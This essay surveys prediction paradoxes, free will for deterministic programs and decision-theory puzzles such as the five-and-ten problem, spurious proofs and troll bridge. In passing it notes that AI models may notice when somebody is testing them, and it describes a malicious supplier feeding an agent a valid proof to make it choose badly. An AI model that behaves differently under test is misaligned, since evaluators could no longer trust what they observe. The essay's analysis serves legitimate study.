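A program can also have too many fixed points. If its probability of cooperating always equals the announced probability, every announcement is correct, and the forecaster in effect chooses the outcome. Palacio-Vera uses the term "trackers" for people who act as they expect others to act, as in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.

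### Forecasts that are right on average

Perdomo shows that forecasters don't need continuity if they randomise. Suppose the observer faces the program that cooperates with probability 0.8 when her forecast is below the threshold and 0.2 when it is above. Before each game she tosses a coin and announces either 0.49 or 0.51. The program then cooperates in half of all games on average, which matches her average forecast of 0.5. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can learn such randomised forecasts efficiently from observed outcomes, without knowing in advance how the outcomes depend on the forecasts.

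The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. An auditor who rounds both forecasts to 0.5 will find no error, because the errors cancel out. But an auditor who separates the games by forecast will find that the program cooperated 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.49 and 20% of the time after 0.51, so every forecast was badly wrong.

Perdomo also warns that forecasts can be well calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies, and still be nearly useless. In his example, announcing a forecast of up to 50% makes the true probability of an event one percentage point higher than the forecast, and announcing a higher forecast makes it one point lower. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a slightly higher number passes the statistical tests, but keeps the event about as uncertain as it can be. A forecaster who announced 0% would be off by one point, and the event would happen only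 1% of the time.

### Do such devices threaten determinism?

Defier is a deterministic program that anybody can run, so its existence is no evidence against determinism. Philosophers have nevertheless debated what such devices imply, mainly because the devices seem to conflict with an idea of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and can therefore calculate the whole future. If this intelligence has to announce its forecast to a device like Defier, it seems that the forecast must be correct and also that the device must make it false.

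The main debate began with a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven, "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior". As Ismael recounts, Scriven also considered a chooser that is never told the prediction. The chooser has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of the result. Scriven concluded that nobody could rationally predict the choice from this information, and so rejected the premise that complete information about a deterministic chooser is enough to predict it. This conclusion goes too far, because if the predictor's method gives a definite answer, a second observer can work out that answer, reverse it and correctly predict the choice, just as an outsider could predict Contrary when the analyser inside it was wrong.

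David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had wrongly assumed that both parties have the time and resources to finish their calculations. Suppose that the predictor runs a copy of the chooser to the end, and the chooser runs a copy of the predictor to the end and reverses the answer. Each then needs more steps than the other, so a faster computer might let one of them finish, but never both. This reply works against Scriven's silent version, but it doesn't help a predictor who has to announce a forecast to Defier. As Ismael points out, extra time and computing power make no difference if the device receives the forecast before it acts.

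Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued that a prediction can be correct for an onlooker even if its subject would not be right to accept it. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of a diner's brain that he will order tea. Believing the prediction would change the brain state she used to make it, so he has no obligation to believe it. She could look for a prediction that allows for the effect of his believing it. MacKay answered that this prediction would be true only if the diner accepted it, so he would be as right to reject it as to accept it.

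The cooperating program illustrates MacKay's answer. The forecast 0.6 is correct if the program uses it, but false if the program ignores all forecasts and cooperates with probability 0.9. MacKay saw room for human freedom in this dependence. The example is a problem for that conclusion because a formula with one subtraction has the same property, and few people would call the formula free.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst credits a 2010 paper by Rummens and Cuypers with emphasising that the announced prediction is a physical event. They deny that determinism implies that some part of the universe could predict everything else in it. In a deterministic universe, the past determines both what the predictor will announce and what the device will do. Nothing guarantees that the two will match, and with a device like Defier they never do. Someone outside the universe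 could write down what the device will do, because her note has no effect on it.

Victor Gijsbers has since argued that every version of the paradox is due to undecidability. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) replies that everything remains decidable in some clear examples. Defier's behavior is decidable too, because anyone can list its response to every possible message. Rummens also notes that a predictor inside the universe may have the correct answer stored in its memory. However, the predictor can't reveal that answer without making it false.

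Ismael rejects the premise that a predictor inside the universe could know enough to calculate the future. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, determines what a lamp will do next, because something not on the list might also act on the lamp. The list determines this only when combined with the statement that nothing else exists, and a predictor inside the universe cannot establish that statement by collecting more facts.

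Relativity makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a predictor in the same room as the lamp forecasts at noon what state the lamp will be in one second later. A pulse of radiation emitted at noon from 200,000 kilometres away would reach the lamp in about two thirds of a second. Nothing that has reached the room by noon can rule out such a pulse.

Dorst is not satisfied with this explanation and rejects a different premise, that the predictor could know the laws of nature even though it will encounter such a device later. Dorst defends Humeanism, the view that the laws are patterns in everything that ever happens, including what the device will do. Knowing the laws would therefore require some knowledge of the future.

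These proposals may explain why Laplace's intelligence could not exist inside the universe, but Defier's observer has a much smaller task. As long as the computer works normally, she doesn't need to know about distant radiation. She can read the rule she needs today, because it is a text in the computer's memory rather than a pattern in the planner's future behaviour. Her announcement fails even though she knows everything relevant. Ismael's account of interference effects fits this case better. On that account, every way of calculating the event has to include the prediction, which interferes with the event. Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox has no implications for the nature of determinism or the predictability of deterministic systems.

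### Players who predict each other

Acting on a prediction about an opponent also gives the opponent some information about that prediction. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games this feedback prevents perfectly rational players from ever learning to predict each other.

Their main example is matching pennies, played once a day. Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Anna predicts that Ben will show tails, so she shows tails. If Ben is a good predictor, he foresees this and shows heads, which makes Anna's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other has the right probabilities.

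A rational player has a reason to randomise only if both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose Ben values a win with tails at 1, a win with heads at *v* and a loss at 0. If he expects Anna to show heads with probability *q*, tails is worth *q* and heads is worth (1 − *q*)*v*. These are equal only if *q* = *v*/(1 + *v*), which is ½ when *v* is 1 and about 0.524 when *v* is 1.1.

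In Foster and Young's version, the prizes are things like ice cream and milkshakes, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Ben bases his forecast on his initial beliefs and the moves so far. On any given day, only finitely many sequences of past moves are possible, so he could make only finitely many forecasts. If *v* is a random number from a continuous range, the probability that one of these forecasts is exactly *v*/(1 + *v*) is zero. Ben therefore never randomises, and by the same argument neither does Anna, so on every day at least one of them makes a bad prediction.

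This simple argument, which builds on work by James Jordan, covers players who care only about the current day. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, whatever they believe at the start and however they learn from the moves they see. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other.

The theorem does not apply to an outsider who knows how the players reason. Suppose all prizes are equal, and each player predicts the other's next move by counting the other's past moves, then plays the best reply. Both start with heads, and Anna shows heads if her count is tied. Anna's first five moves are then heads, heads, heads, tails, tails, while Ben's are heads followed by four tails. Before the fifth round, Ben has seen three heads and one tails, so he forecasts heads with a probability of 75%, although Anna is certain to show tails. An outsider who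 knows both players' rules can work out every move by hand. Even without knowing them, she might notice a pattern, because in games like this one the long-run frequencies of moves under this counting rule approach the equilibrium.

### Restoring consistency by randomising

Foster and Young's players learn only from each other's moves. Giving them each other's code would not be enough if each tried to predict the other by running that code, as two Mirrors do. Demski and Garrabrant describe a solution called a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers no ordinary program could compute. An ordinary oracle can answer questions only about programs that don't consult it. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that do, and it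 avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random.

The questions have the form "Does this program return the motorway with a probability above *x*?" The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above *x* and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly *x*, it may give either answer, with any probability.

Suppose a version of Defier asks the oracle whether it will itself return the motorway with a probability above ½. If the answer is "yes", it returns the river road, and if the answer is "no", it returns the motorway. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The program then returns the motorway with probability 1 − *r*, which leaves three cases:

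- If 1 − *r* is above ½, the oracle must always answer "yes". Then *r* is 1 and the program never returns the motorway, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − *r* is below ½, the oracle must always answer "no". Then *r* is 0 and the program always returns the motorway, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − *r* is exactly ½, the oracle may randomise, and *r* = ½ is consistent.

If the program asked about a probability above 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 70% of the time, and the program would return the motorway exactly 30% of the time. Matching pennies is similar. Suppose the prizes are equal and each player's program asks whether the other shows heads with probability above ½, then makes the best reply to the answer. The only consistent solution is for both to show heads half the time, which is the game's equilibrium.

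Like Perdomo's coin toss, this makes the probabilities right without making each answer a good forecast. Once Defier receives the answer "yes", it is certain to return the river road. The oracle's answers are consistent because they are about the odds before anyone knows which answer it will give.

No ordinary program can replace the oracle. If one could, a variant of Contrary could calculate which answer about itself was more likely, count a tie as "yes", and always do the opposite.

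But a program can approximate a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) proves that for programs with any finite list of possible outputs, some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can print a series of guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities. The program does this by working through more and more questions on a finer and finer grid of probabilities. However, nobody has a general way to tell when the current guess is close enough. This doesn't matter for the small version of Defier, because the three cases above already give the exact answer.

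Demski and Garrabrant also note that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. So although the oracle shows that programs can have consistent beliefs about each other, it isn't a practical method of prediction.

### Is the program or the channel responsible?

An engineer can predict Defier correctly if she disconnects its message box. She can also make a correct prediction if she leaves the box connected but replaces Defier with a planner that ignores the messages. The obstacle therefore requires both a channel that carries the forecast to the program and a response that has no fixed point.

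A prediction given to a program will always be wrong if the program's rule is to output something other than what was predicted, whatever else the program does. An inverter, one of the simplest parts of a computer chip, outputs 0 when it receives 1 and 1 when it receives 0. If someone has to use her forecast of its output as its input, the forecast will always be wrong. The same would be true of a payroll program with a similar rule. Neither of them weighs options, refers to itself or models another agent, so the obstacle is not special to programs that do.

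As Scriven's chooser shows, a program that can repeat the observer's calculation can obtain her forecast without receiving a message from her. She can prevent this by using information or computing time that the program doesn't have. That may be difficult in practice, for example with AI models that notice when somebody is testing them. A program that predicts its own choice can't keep the prediction from itself, because it is also the predictor. But an observer who can't keep her forecast from Defier still knows what it will return for each message she might send.

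## In what sense could a deterministic program have acted otherwise?

An observer who doesn't show a program her forecasts still has to describe what the program did not do. The route planner returned the river road, which takes 25 minutes, rather than the motorway, which takes 30, or the road through town, which takes 40. An engineer would naturally explain this by saying that the planner could have returned the motorway, but the motorway was slower. Yet the planner is deterministic, so it is hard to see how it could have returned anything else.

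Computer scientists and philosophers have defined several senses in which a deterministic program could have acted otherwise. None requires randomness, but they don't all apply to the same programs.

### What a program can do from where it sits

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave an early definition of "can" in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They described the world as a system of finite automata, simple machines that send one another signals. At each time step, an automaton's state determines the signals it sends, and its state and the signals it receives determine its next state. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines and feed our own signals into the rest of the system. The automaton *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would eventually make the condition true.

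Suppose a room and a boiler controller form such a system. Each minute the room gets one degree warmer if the controller's signal is "on" and one degree colder if it is "off", but it never goes above 30 degrees or below 5. The controller reads the temperature every minute and sets its signal for the next minute to "on" if the reading is below 18 and "off" otherwise. If the room starts at 17 degrees and the first signal is "off", the temperature goes 17, 16, 17, 18, 19, 18, and then repeats this six-minute cycle forever.

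The room therefore never reaches 25 degrees. But if we disconnect the controller and send "on" eight times, the room goes from 17 to 25. According to the definition, the controller can heat the room to 25 degrees, although it never will. It cannot heat the room to 35 degrees, because no sequence of signals gets the temperature past 30.

In a paper on free will for robots, McCarthy (2000) restated the definition and illustrated it with three automata that each store a whole number, starting at 0. At every tick, the second automaton adds to its number whatever the first sends it, plus twice whatever the third sends. The first sends 2 at the start and 1 after that, while the third always sends 0. The second automaton's number therefore jumps from 0 to 2 and keeps growing, so it is never 1. The first automaton can make it 1 by sending 1 at the start, but it doesn't. The third cannot, because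 the 2 from the first immediately takes the number past 1, and the number never falls. (McCarthy's comment on this step has 1 where the equations give 2, but the conclusion is correct.)

If the system also receives signals from outside, the definition can allow only fixed sequences of signals as replacements for the controller, or it can also allow devices that read the inputs. Suppose a visitor types 1 or 2 on a keypad, and a door opens if the controller's next signal is the same number. Under the first version, the controller cannot open the door, because whatever sequence we choose, the visitor's numbers might never match it. Under the second version, it can, because a device that copied the visitor's number would open the door every time. McCarthy expected both versions to be useful.

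In both versions, what an automaton can do depends on its position in the system, not on what is inside it. If we replace the controller with a box that always sends "off", the box can also, in this sense, heat the room to 25 degrees. McCarthy accepted this consequence and treated having options as separate from knowing about them.

### Greedy John

The boiler controller never compares 25 degrees with any other temperature, so it seems odd to call its behaviour a choice. McCarthy (2002) set a stricter condition in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, where a system exercises this kind of free will only if it works out the consequences of alternative actions and then does the one whose consequences it prefers.

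McCarthy formalised the idea by placing one theory inside another. In the inner theory, a function, Result(*a*, *s*), gives the situation that follows if action *a* takes place in situation *s*. This theory branches because it gives a result for each action without specifying which action takes place. The outer theory adds a rule for which action actually occurs. An agent with two possible actions does the first if it prefers the first result, and otherwise does the second. This rule makes the whole theory deterministic.

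McCarthy's example is a man called greedy John:

1. Action A1 leads to a situation in which John has $2 million, and action A2 leads to one in which he has $1 million.
2. John prefers any situation in which he is richer, so he prefers the result of A1.
3. By the rule about what occurs, John does A1.

John never ends up with $1 million, but we need that figure to infer which result he prefers, and therefore what he does. The action he doesn't take is thus part of the explanation for the one he takes. Likewise, an engineer uses both the 30 and the 40 to derive that the route planner returns the river road.

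McCarthy argues that we can consistently describe the result of an action that a deterministic agent was never going to take. In his account, the situations in the inner theory are approximate objects that the agent uses for its calculations, not complete states of the world. The description of A2's result covers John's wealth but not the brain state that would have led him to take A2.

### "Could" as a label inside a planner

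*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a similar planning program to explain the word "could". The program begins with a starting state and a list of actions. It labels every state that an action leads to as "reachable", then every state that a further action leads to, and so on until the goal has the label. If the start is San Jose and the listed actions are driving from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, the program labels San Francisco and then Berkeley. On Yudkowsky's account, people's feeling that they could do something is what such a label feels like from inside.

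The basic actions get the label automatically, because otherwise the program would have nothing to search. So a man can truthfully say "I could jump off this cliff" even if his brain works in such a way that he never will. He means that he would go over the edge if he chose to, and this can be true even if it is physically impossible for him to choose to. Yudkowsky warns against confusing this with the "could" of probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" is a statement about risk and doesn't imply I could have one whenever I wanted.

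A commenter using the name Joseph Knecht objected that the explanation is circular, because "reachable" means "possible to reach" and Yudkowsky had challenged readers to explain "could" without using "possible" or its synonyms. Yudkowsky replied that the label might as well be "fizzbin". The program labels its actions and whatever reliably follows from them "fizzbin", then returns the labelled actions that lead to the goal. Knecht answered that this still divides states into those that it is possible to label and those that it isn't. But the program is deterministic, and when it has finished, some entries in its memory have the label and others don't. An engineer can inspect the memory to see which entries have it, so the labelling itself isn't circular.

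Knecht's objection is harder to answer when a label is wrong. Suppose a flood washed away the bridge on the river road last night, but the planner's map still shows it. The planner labels the far bank reachable, although no car will get there. An engineer who calls this a mistake needs a sense of "can get there" that doesn't come from the label.

McCarthy and Hayes define a sense in which a deterministic program could have acted otherwise. She treats the planner as one automaton and the car and roads as others, disconnects the planner, and finds that no sequence of instructions takes the car across the river. This test doesn't presuppose the idea of possibility, since the sequences are just lists of symbols and the rules of the remaining system determine what follows from each. For the boiler controller, anyone can check the eight "on" signals by hand. For a real room, she must also assume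 that the room would obey the same rules if it received signals it never in fact receives. The definition therefore explains "could" in terms of "would", and a philosopher who finds "would" equally puzzling will want a further explanation. Yudkowsky needs the same assumption, because the planner must have a model in which it can stipulate an action and work out the effects. Engineers also make this assumption when they say what a payroll system would print for an employee who doesn't exist.

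Knecht also attacked the phrase "if I wanted". In a deterministic world, somebody who doesn't want to jump was never going to want to, so the phrase seems no better than "if 1 = 2". Yudkowsky replied that 1 is obviously not 2, but people don't know which decision is determined until they have made it. He conceded that this was the only difference, which makes the meaning of "could" depend on the decider's ignorance. McCarthy and Hayes don't need this reply. They describe a different system, in which the program isn't connected, so they never suppose that the same program sends a different signal on the same input.

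Another commenter asked whether a slow algorithm has more choices than a fast one. On the way from London to Brighton, A* may never label Leeds, while a cruder planner that explores the whole map does. It would be strange if that gave the cruder planner more options. The commenter suggested talking about the space of states instead of the search. An engineer could count as an option every place on the planner's map that roads connect to the start, even if the search never reached it. Both planners then have the same options, but those options are facts about the map, and she can no longer find all of them in a log of the run.

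### The same moves with and without looking ahead

Two programs can make identical moves even if only one of them compares its options. McCarthy's example is tic-tac-toe. The usual program tries out its moves and the opponent's replies. But each of the nine squares is empty or contains an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and another program could look up the right move for each in a table. McCarthy holds that the program that looks ahead has simple deterministic free will and that the one that uses the table does not. He draws the same contrast for chess, where Ken Thompson had built programs that use tables to play endings with five or fewer pieces.

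Even if the two programs give the same output for every input, editing their code reveals a difference that supports saying only one of them chooses. Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. In the program that looks ahead, an engineer can swap the scores for winning and losing, and it immediately plays the new game well. In the other, she has to replace much of the table. The explanations of a single move also differ. The first program avoided the corner because the opponent could then have forced a win, while the second printed "centre" because that was the entry for the position. Somebody, or some program, probably compared moves when making the table, but that comparison happened earlier and outside the program that uses it.

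Because an ape has no code we can read, McCarthy proposed a behavioural experiment to find out whether apes look ahead. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize then bounces off six baffles, which send it to the ape or to a rival. Each baffle has two settings, which makes 64 combinations. If an ape that has practised on 32 of them succeeds with the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it reasonable to conclude that it predicts the bounces. Success would show that the ape had not just memorised the 32 practice cases, but a program with all 64 answers in a table would also succeed, so we have to inspect a program to find out whether it looks ahead.

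List disagrees with McCarthy about chess programs. For List, a system has free will only if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent with alternatives and causal control over its actions. He thinks it would be an over-interpretation to credit a chess computer with free will. The computer seems to qualify, because it considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, but one can also describe it as a device with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. List thinks this description, which contains no choices, explains the behaviour equally well.

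List mentions a possible reply in a footnote. If we need the scores to define the fixed rule, we may not have eliminated the choice. The table gives the rule without scores for tic-tac-toe, but nobody could write out such a table for a whole game of chess, so the practical way to state the rule is to describe the search. This favours McCarthy's claim that comparing alternatives is part of how a chess program works. List can still answer that a description of moves and scores involves no beliefs or desires. He and McCarthy agree about what happens inside the computer, but disagree about whether comparing options is enough for choice or whether the system must also be an agent in a richer sense.

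List also looks beyond behaviour. He uses "causal control" to mean that an agent's intentional states make the difference to what it does. If the agent didn't have the intention, it wouldn't act that way, and if it had the same intention in similar circumstances, it would. Swapping the scores in the tic-tac-toe program is a similar test, but the table has no comparable part that an engineer could change.

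### Alternatives that disappear on closer inspection

For List, whether a system could have acted otherwise depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose the planner stores times in seconds, but an engineer's report rounds them to minutes. The report shows 25 minutes for both the motorway and the river road, so given only the report, the planner might return either. The stored times, 25 minutes 20 seconds and 25 minutes 10 seconds, determine which one it returns. A system can therefore be deterministic in its details and still have several possible futures under a coarser description. List argues that if the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent making choices, the possibilities at that level are the ones that matter for free will.

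This works less well for the evening when the report shows 30, 25 and 40. Even the coarse description then determines the result, if it includes the rule that the planner returns the road with the smallest number. List accepts that choices can be predictable. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he insists that the choice is still his. But in such a case, leaving out detail isn't enough to provide alternatives, because the remaining description already determines which one occurs.

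A related difficulty is that the answer may depend on who is explaining the program. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who compute a chess program's next move from the electronics. Somebody with less computing power could run the program on another computer. A human player might see only that all but two moves would be disasters, and be unable to tell which of the two the program will make. Both moves are possible in the player's model because the player can't calculate far enough. List would attribute free will to an AI system if it were so complex that explanations without agency became infeasible in practice. Such explanations might remain feasible for the Martians, so it is hard to see how they and we could reach the same verdict.

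Gordon Seidoh Worley wanted an account of decisions that does not appeal to experience, foreknowledge or a predictor's uncertainty. McCarthy and Hayes's definition meets all three demands. An engineer who doesn't know the controller's code can still work out that it can heat the room to 25 degrees, and this is true both before and after the run. The greedy John theory also meets the demands, since someone who already knows that John will take A1 can still calculate what A2 would bring. Yudkowsky's labels meet them too, if we treat the labels as entries in memory that remain in the log after the run. Yudkowsky's reply about "if I wanted" does not, because it relies on the decider's ignorance. List's test needs neither a report of experience nor foreknowledge, but it may fail the third demand if what counts as the best explanation depends on how much the explainer can compute.

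None of these accounts shows that the same program could have returned a different road for the same input. If "could have acted otherwise" means that, no deterministic program could have acted otherwise, and studying the code further won't change this.

### Where does the agent end?

One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post compared talk of unused capacities to saying he could fly to the moon if not for gravity. McCarthy and Hayes can answer that gravity belongs to the surroundings, which we hold fixed, while the agent's preferences belong to the part we disconnect. But this answer depends on where we draw the boundary between the two, which someone has to choose.

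McCarthy shows that what a person "can" do depends on where we cut between the part that decides and the part it controls. If we cut at the joints and feed in arbitrary movements, the person can jump over a building. If we cut where nerve impulses reach the muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned how, because the right impulses would keep him upright. If we cut further in, at an imaginary "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the president's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it, although he can dial the same digits if somebody reads them out. If we kept cutting further in, we would eventually reach a sense of "can" in which people can do only what they actually do. McCarthy concludes that no single notion of "can" is best and that several are useful.

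McCarthy thinks some ways of dividing up the world are better than others. He imagines a Martian who groups all the heads at a meeting into one automaton and all the bodies into another. We could reply that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with other heads, and will go on doing so after the meeting ends. McCarthy supports this with a counting argument that few systems can be split into parts that exchange only a few signals.

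The extreme case, in which the parts exchange no signals, is easy to calculate. In an automaton with 100 states, each state can have any of the 100 as its successor, so there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible rules. To split it into two parts with ten states each, we arrange the 100 states in a ten-by-ten square, with the row as the state of one part and the column as the state of the other. If neither part affects the other, each has 10¹⁰ possible rules, so the pair has 10²⁰. There are fewer than 10¹⁵⁸ ways to arrange the states in the square, so at most one rule in 10²² allows such a split. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a system that divides neatly in one way also divided neatly in a second, unrelated way. McCarthy infers that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has an objective and preferred status.

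The argument counts all rules equally, as if somebody had picked the system at random. It is a good reason to reject the division into heads and bodies, but it isn't enough to choose between nested boundaries. Engineers build programs from parts within parts, with narrow connections at every level, and McCarthy's own boundaries at the joints, the muscles and the will are nested in the same way.

The route planner has several such boundaries. If an engineer draws the boundary between the planner and the screen, the planner can return any text, including the names of roads that don't exist. If she treats only the final comparison as the agent and the list of candidates as its surroundings, it can return any of the three roads on the list. If she treats the traffic feed as the agent and the planner as part of the fixed surroundings, the feed can put the motorway on the screen by reporting a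 time below 25 minutes. She can check in the code that all three statements are true, but she can't learn from the code which boundary somebody has in mind when asking whether "the planner" could have returned the motorway. She would also have to choose a boundary before saying whether the tax module of a payroll system can cause a wrong payslip.

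## Is the problem of choice different for the program itself?

An engineer can disconnect the route planner to find out what it could have returned, but the planner can't disconnect itself in the middle of a choice. If it also reasons about its own code, it may be able to derive its own output like any other fact about the world, and it may then have to evaluate an action it has already ruled out.

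The simplest example is the five-and-ten problem. A program may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and only the amount counts. Demski and Garrabrant present code for an agent program, A, and for its world, U, which returns the number of dollars that A gets. Slightly rewritten, it looks like this:

```
A:  search, within a time limit, for a proof of a sentence of the form
      "if A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y"
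      where x and y are 0, 5 or 10, and x is greater than y
    if the search finds one, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U:  if A returns 10, return 10
    if A returns 5, return 5
```

The two programs can refer to each other's text by the trick that quines use. A takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better, and if the time limit is long enough, it takes the $5. Its rule looks sensible, and in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a LessWrong post about the same problem, Demski recalls that somebody once seriously proposed an agent like this.

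### Conditioning on something that will not happen

The problem arises even before proofs are involved. A common way to evaluate an action is to condition on it, which means looking only at the cases in which the agent takes it. Suppose a program assigns a probability of 1/100 to taking the $5 note, and the same probability to taking it and ending up with $5. The probability of ending up with $5, given that it takes the note, is the probability of both divided by the probability of taking the note, or 0.01/0.01 = 1.

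If the program has worked out from its own code that it will take the $10, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 has no value. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard Bayesian agents can't easily avoid this, because such agents give probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code, so a Bayesian agent that has its own code is already certain of its choice.

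One remedy is to keep every probability above zero, because no program can rule out a hardware fault. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays have hit it. Given that it takes the best action, it would pay a lot to be reset. If the reset costs $20, an agent that conditions on taking the $10 note expects to lose $10, so it prefers the $5. The conditional expectation is now defined, but it is calculated for a damaged agent instead of one working normally.

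### How a valid proof leads to the smaller note

A doesn't use probabilities, but its proofs cause a similar error. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". The second half looks false to anyone who has read U. The argument that A will nevertheless find a proof of P goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof that A's search would reach. In P, *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so A returns 5.
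2. U then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half starts with "if A returns 10". A returns 5, so this condition is false, which makes the "if" sentence true.
4. Both halves of P are therefore true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. A finds the proof and returns 5.

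Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and it can prove that only because it rejects the $10, but the proof contains no mistake. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since a longer search makes A more likely to find the proof.

An outsider who ignores the time limit can confirm the result with the level-by-level method used for FairBot and its relatives. At level 0 everything counts as provable, so A returns 5. P is then true at level 0, so A returns 5 at level 1, and likewise at every later level.

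A reader of the LessWrong post asked why the same reasoning doesn't produce a proof in favour of the $10. Demski answered that the asymmetry is in A's code, which checks for a proof in favour of the $5 and treats the $10 as the default. If a programmer swapped the two, A would take the $10, for an equally bad reason. A fairer agent might accept the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions and take whichever action the proof favours. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true payoffs follow from U in a line or two. But if U reaches the same result through a long calculation, proofs that work through the calculation are also long, while the spurious proof stays short because it bypasses the calculation. Demski remarks that people who build theorem provers don't usually consider that the order of a search might affect which theorems are true.

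Checking proofs more carefully does not solve the problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside. If the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out the answer for itself. A malicious supplier can give it a valid proof that makes it choose badly. The paper credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem.

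Another reader, Ian Televan, didn't see what had gone wrong, since A wasn't written to find the largest payoff and does exactly what its code prescribes. That is correct, and an outside analyst would describe A the same way. Demski's complaint was about the design, because someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might write such an agent by accident and expect it to take the $10.

### Playing chicken with the universe

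One way to repair A is to prevent it from proving what it will do. Under the chicken rule, A first searches for proofs about its own choice. If it finds a proof that it won't return 10, it returns 10 at once, and if it finds a proof that it won't return 5, it returns 5. A then does the opposite of what it predicts about itself, just as Defier does the opposite of what its messages predict.

Suppose P still had a proof. The second half of P is "if A returns 10, U returns 0", but U's code gives "if A returns 10, U returns 10". U can't return both, so one more line proves that A doesn't return 10. If the first search runs a little longer than the second, A finds this proof and returns 10, which makes the proven statement false. A system that proves only truths therefore contains no such proof of P. The same applies to every other sentence that would make A take the $5, because each has 0 or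 5 in place of *y*. A finds nothing and takes the $10.

As with Searcher, an outsider who trusts the formal system can predict the result, but A can't prove it. If A proved that it won't return 5, it would return 5.

Whether the rule works depends on how the program searches. Scott Garrabrant warned in the comments that an unsystematic search might miss the sentence "I take the $5" and instead find "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". This second sentence would not trigger the rule, but the spurious argument could still rely on it.

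Demski mentions another repair, which is to look first for a proof of the highest payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent starts by looking for a proof that some action brings $10. If it took the $5 note because of a spurious proof that the note would bring $10, it would get $5, which would contradict the proof. A spurious conclusion can become true only if it assigns a low payoff to an action that the agent then doesn't take.

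### A troll under the bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that neither repair solves. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses for a stupid reason, a troll under the bridge blows it up and the agent gets −10.

Suppose the agent is certain of everything Peano arithmetic proves. Under a version of the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and stays if it assigns staying a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or stays if they tie. Crossing for a stupid reason, in the troll's sense, means crossing because of the chicken rule.

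Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that crossing brings −10. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule, since staying has the better payoff. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does bring −10. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that crossing brings −10 without the supposition. The agent is therefore certain that crossing brings −10, and it stays.

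The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent would still refuse to cross, although the possible gain would be ten million times the possible loss. A one-line program that always crosses would get 10 points, because it doesn't contain the rule that provokes the troll.

Choosing the action with the best provable payoff, as a repair, also fails. Suppose the agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing brings 10, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. At level 0 the system counts as inconsistent, so the agent crosses and gets −10. "Crossing brings 10" is therefore false at level 0, so it doesn't count as provable at any later level, and the agent doesn't cross at any of those levels.

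Some readers have thought the agent reasonable. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, which would mean proving its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. This is a fair defence of an agent that acts only on proofs, but a much weaker one of an agent that weighs probabilities, since that agent could accept a small risk that its logic is unsound. Its reasoning is like that of a chess player who rejects a move because "only a madwoman would play this, and a madwoman would lose". She might reject the best move on the board, because she has called the move insane before working out what it leads to.

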